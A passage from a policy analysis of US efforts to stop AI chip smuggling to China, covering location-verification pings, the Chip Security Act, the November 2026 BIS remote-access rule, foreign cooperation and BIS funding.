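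But the buyer would have needed to produce only those eight. An AI chip is small enough to carry on a plane, and southern China is a few hours' flight from most of Southeast Asia. The Chinese customer would have to find the right chip, take it out of a working server and get it through customs before the deadline. That is a lot of work, but much less than the defendants allegedly put into thousands of dummy servers. BIS could make it harder by shortening the deadline, but honest owners would then fail more often.

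Fist and Grunewald call on-site inspection the "gold standard". It would avoid this problem if inspectors came unannounced, giving the owner no time to prepare, and read the chips' electronic IDs instead of relying on printed labels.

### Checking location by software

There is no public sign that BIS has set up a registry like the one Fist and Grunewald proposed. In their 2025 CNAS paper, they proposed notifying BIS when controlled chips change owners and using software to verify where the chips are. The notifications would keep the ownership record current, and the software would replace much of the inspectors' work.

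Location verification usually measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless someone has extracted its secret key.

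BIS could check every connected chip this way as often as it liked, instead of checking one in 2,000 each year. In principle, it could then notice the loss of a few hundred chips. A smuggler could keep the chips offline, but their failure to respond would give BIS a reason to investigate. BIS would still need some record of where each chip belongs, because a check could correctly place a chip in Thailand when it had been sold for use in Indonesia.

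The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. It judged these timed messages, or pings, more robust than mail-in inspections, and cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. It would still send inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. CSET also recommends making a single body, such as BIS or the chip designers, responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. This would require something much like the 2023 registry.

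CSET expects location verification to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it warns that the technology has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS mandates any.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed its own location software, which customers could choose whether to install. It estimates which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The software might help an honest data center keep track of its chips, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it, so it would have to be compulsory to be much use for enforcement.

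### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of verification. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips sent abroad. The department could choose pings, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or other methods.

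Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. The Supermicro allegations make this a serious objection, because Commerce could satisfy the bill with visits much like the one for which Sun allegedly prepared dummy servers. However, the quoted text would not prevent Commerce from making unannounced visits.

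Supporters say the technology to track chips already exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Even if Foster is right that Nvidia can build such a system, smugglers might still be able to defeat it, which is CSET's main worry.

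The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law in 2026 is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November lawmakers were considering adding three chip security bills to the defense bill, including the Chip Security Act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, but it doesn't say whether the Chip Security Act was among them. As of that date the act had not become law, and Congress was still deciding which chip measures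 to include in the defense bill.

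## Buyer screening, checks abroad and the enforcement budget

A registry would reveal missing chips only after someone had sold them. Fist and Grunewald also wanted exporters to screen large buyers before a sale, other governments to check buyers in their own countries, and Congress to give BIS more money. In the CNAS paper, they favored measures that apply at the point of sale, work in any country, and need few officials and no new money from Congress, though the budget increase does not meet the last of these criteria.

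### Licenses for large orders

Under the screening proposal, the Commerce Department would require a license, or at least a report, for high-volume chip exports. BIS would approve applications by default, so the exporter would do most of the work. The exporter might have to visit the buyer's premises before or after shipment, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and require the buyer by contract to get a BIS license before reselling any chips. To reduce the work further, BIS could vet each buyer once and then let it import unlimited quantities, much as it already does for some encryption products.

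Fist and Grunewald don't say how many chips would count as high volume. They suggest adapting an existing exemption for shipments of limited value, with the cap set in dollars or in chips. The exemption forbids splitting an order to stay under the cap, but they admit that smugglers could still split orders among customers.

The proposal targets front companies, such as the cloud provider in the 2023 model that buys 8,000 chips a year. It would do little about shell companies that buy 100 chips each from distributors. That is a serious limitation if the 2025 CNAS estimate is right that most smuggled chips went through resellers.

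Buyer screening might not stop large buyers. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, dummy servers can fool inspectors on a site visit. Requiring approval by US staff would have taken the decision away from the general manager of the Taiwan office, but a co-founder of the company is also accused of getting holds lifted. A resale clause gives the exporter grounds to sue, but that is unlikely to deter a buyer already willing to break US law.

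Vetting each buyer only once seems the riskiest part. If the buyer in the Supermicro case had held a license for unlimited quantities, its growing orders would not have triggered another BIS review.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a volume threshold in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for small buyers. Each buyer could have received about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, based on a combined performance limit of 26.9 million trillion and a score of about 15,800 trillion per H100. The front company in the 2023 model would have needed a license, but the shell companies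 would not.

The Diffusion Rule never affected smugglers. Industry and US allies objected to it, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and set up a new licensing system. It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, meaning that it already applies although the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

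The rule requires a license to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This closes the gap that let Nvidia sell to a distributor in Singapore without a license. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Under a separate part, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Renting computing power had been legal because BIS decided in 2009 that providing it remotely was not an export, a view it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

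The threshold for that license is a combined score of 12 million trillion, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones that work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centers that already supply this much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

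The rule resembles the 2023 proposal in some ways, but it selects transactions quite differently.

| | 2023 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What requires a license | A large order, in any country | Shipment to one of five countries, or use in a data center that supplies Chinese companies above the threshold |
| How BIS decides | Presumption of approval | Case by case, for the data center license |
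| What the exporter must do | Visit the buyer, approve the sale in the US, add a resale clause | Investigate who owns or controls the customer; report sales to exempt US companies |
| What happens later | The buyer needs a license to resell | The holder needs a license for some transfers and changes of use |

The duty to investigate ownership, which also applies to data centers and foreign chip factories, is probably the most useful addition. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell controlled chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any foreign country. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this rule still applied. An exporter that checks only a shell company's address will miss its Chinese parent. Ownership checks should catch careless smugglers but will do less against those who find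 a local willing to be listed as the owner.

The exemption for US companies may be a weak point. Prosecutors say the Janford network bought its chips through a company in Florida, so a smuggler might also use an American parent company to buy chips in Malaysia. BIS would at least receive a report of the sale and could follow up.

The CNAS paper had listed the rule's four Southeast Asian countries, but not Brazil, among nine places where buyers needed more checking. The overlap is no evidence that the paper influenced the rule, since these countries were well-known transit points by 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

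These rules could reduce smuggling or increase it. License requirements make it harder to buy chips in the places smugglers have used most, but the limits on data centers take away a legal alternative to smuggling. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia has more reason to pay someone to smuggle chips into China.

### Checks by other governments

BIS could make few end-use checks itself, so Fist and Grunewald proposed that the US government persuade other countries to verify buyers, using programs modeled on BIS's and training from its staff. Their list included India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The US could offer these countries something in return, perhaps through a trade agreement or the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a US-led initiative that deals partly with supply chains.

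These governments would need a good reason to agree, because the checks would cost them money and might drive away data center investment, all to enforce another country's law. The November rule relies on threats. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

Singapore has probably done the most of the three governments whose actions are best known. In February 2025 it charged three people with fraud in a case that the media linked to Nvidia chips, and prosecutors later said the case involved $390 million in transactions, according to sources cited in the 2025 CNAS paper. Because fraud is a crime under Singapore's own law, prosecutors can charge smugglers who lie to suppliers without having to enforce US export rules.

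Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed over its purchases of Nvidia chips. US agents and Singaporean officials checked the company in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026). This joint check is close to what Fist and Grunewald had in mind. It evidently didn't settle the matter, because the investigation was still open in late 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation on December 1. Days earlier, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had said he did not want the country to become a route around US controls.

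Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament the same day that his government lacked the basic information it needed to enforce the new restrictions. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026). He had asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's data center customers so that officials could record them and monitor whether the equipment later left the country. BIS could have supplied much of that list from the registry that Fist and Grunewald proposed. Without a registry, a partner government has to get the names from Nvidia, server makers and distributors, or from its own customs records.

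In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager. Like the fraud case in Singapore, this is a criminal prosecution of particular suspects. A verification program like the one proposed in 2023 would routinely check buyers, including those not yet under suspicion.

### More money for BIS

Fourth, the paper recommended that Congress give BIS about $57 million more a year from fiscal year 2025. About $10 million to $12 million would pay for the registry and inspections. The remaining $45 million or so would go toward modernizing enforcement along the lines that Gregory Allen, Emily Benson and William Reinsch of the think tank CSIS had proposed in 2022. Investigations could take years, partly because BIS had too few staff and had trouble using trade and license data the government already held.

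BIS's core budget for administering and enforcing export controls had grown only about 2.5 percent after inflation since 2020, although the agency had far more to control. Fist and Grunewald admitted that new money might be politically difficult to get but thought BIS would need it as the number of controlled chips abroad grew.

BIS's whole budget was $191 million in June 2025, so the proposed $57 million would have increased it by about 30 percent. By then the White House had requested $313 million for fiscal year 2026, and Fist and Grunewald urged Congress to grant the full amount. They calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three deals described in the press, while BIS spent $55 million a year on export enforcement.

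Fist and Grunewald also argued that the budget increase would probably pay for itself in fines, since several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. The law might allow penalties that large, but BIS would collect much less in practice. A shell company in Malaysia may have no money left once it has shipped the chips, and its owners may be in China.

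Additional enforcement staff would also need leads. To find and share them, the 2025 paper proposed that US intelligence agencies make export enforcement a top priority for collection and set up a joint team with the Commerce Department. It also suggested paying informants. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Each award is between 10 and 30 percent of the penalty, so the tips led to roughly $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. In April 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bipartisan bill to create a similar program for export violations.

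Fist and Grunewald would go further and allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. Both ideas seem well suited to chip smuggling because it takes many people, any of whom might have something to report. Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about the orders, and workers allegedly peeled Nvidia labels off chips in the Hao Global case. But a share of a penalty is worth something only if the violator can pay, so these rewards would probably work best against established companies such as server makers and distributors.

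### The case against relying on enforcement

Stricter enforcement also affects honest buyers. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026). If so, legitimate data centers there have lost their supply, at least for a while. The exemption for American companies could also put local competitors at a disadvantage. Young (2026) raises this concern for companies based in Singapore in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, but reports that operators expected only limited disruption. One of them, Singtel, planned to work with the Singaporean government to get licenses.

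Smugglers can also move to countries the new rule doesn't cover. Chip exports to Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates have required licenses since October 2023, but India, the Philippines and Taiwan, which were also on the CNAS list, are not among the rule's five countries. The commerce secretary can add more countries, but probably only after smuggled chips have started passing through them. The worldwide license requirement for large orders proposed in 2023 would apply wherever smugglers moved.

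China also gets computing power from legally exported H20s and Huawei chips. If the median 2025 CNAS estimate is right, stopping all smuggling in 2024 would still have left China with about 90 percent of the training capacity it acquired that year and 94 percent of the capacity for running models. It would also have given Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. Fist and Grunewald reply that Huawei's chips are not yet a full replacement for Nvidia's, which perform better, are easier to get in quantity and have more mature software. But more customers would help Huawei improve its chips faster.

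The US government could also reduce smuggling without any policing by letting companies sell China more chips legally, as it began to do with the H200. That helps if the aim is to stop lawbreaking, but not if the aim is to limit China's computing power, because a licensed H200 adds as much computing power as a smuggled one.

Fist and Grunewald answer most of these objections by arguing that enforcement is worthwhile even if smuggling continues, because it makes chips more expensive for China. In 2024, however, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States. The 2025 paper also cites a September 2024 Financial Times article headlined "Nvidia's AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US". Rents depend on local demand as well as chip prices, but if enforcement had made chips much more expensive for Chinese buyers, it would probably have raised rents too.

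Better enforcement could still be good value for money. Suppose an extra $57 million a year raised the cost of each smuggled chip by $1,000. At Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025, Chinese buyers would pay $280 million more, about five times what the US government had spent. But at $35,000 a chip, $280 million would buy only 8,000 chips, about 3 percent of the number smuggled. To slow Chinese AI development noticeably, enforcement would have to raise prices by far more or stop a large share of the shipments.
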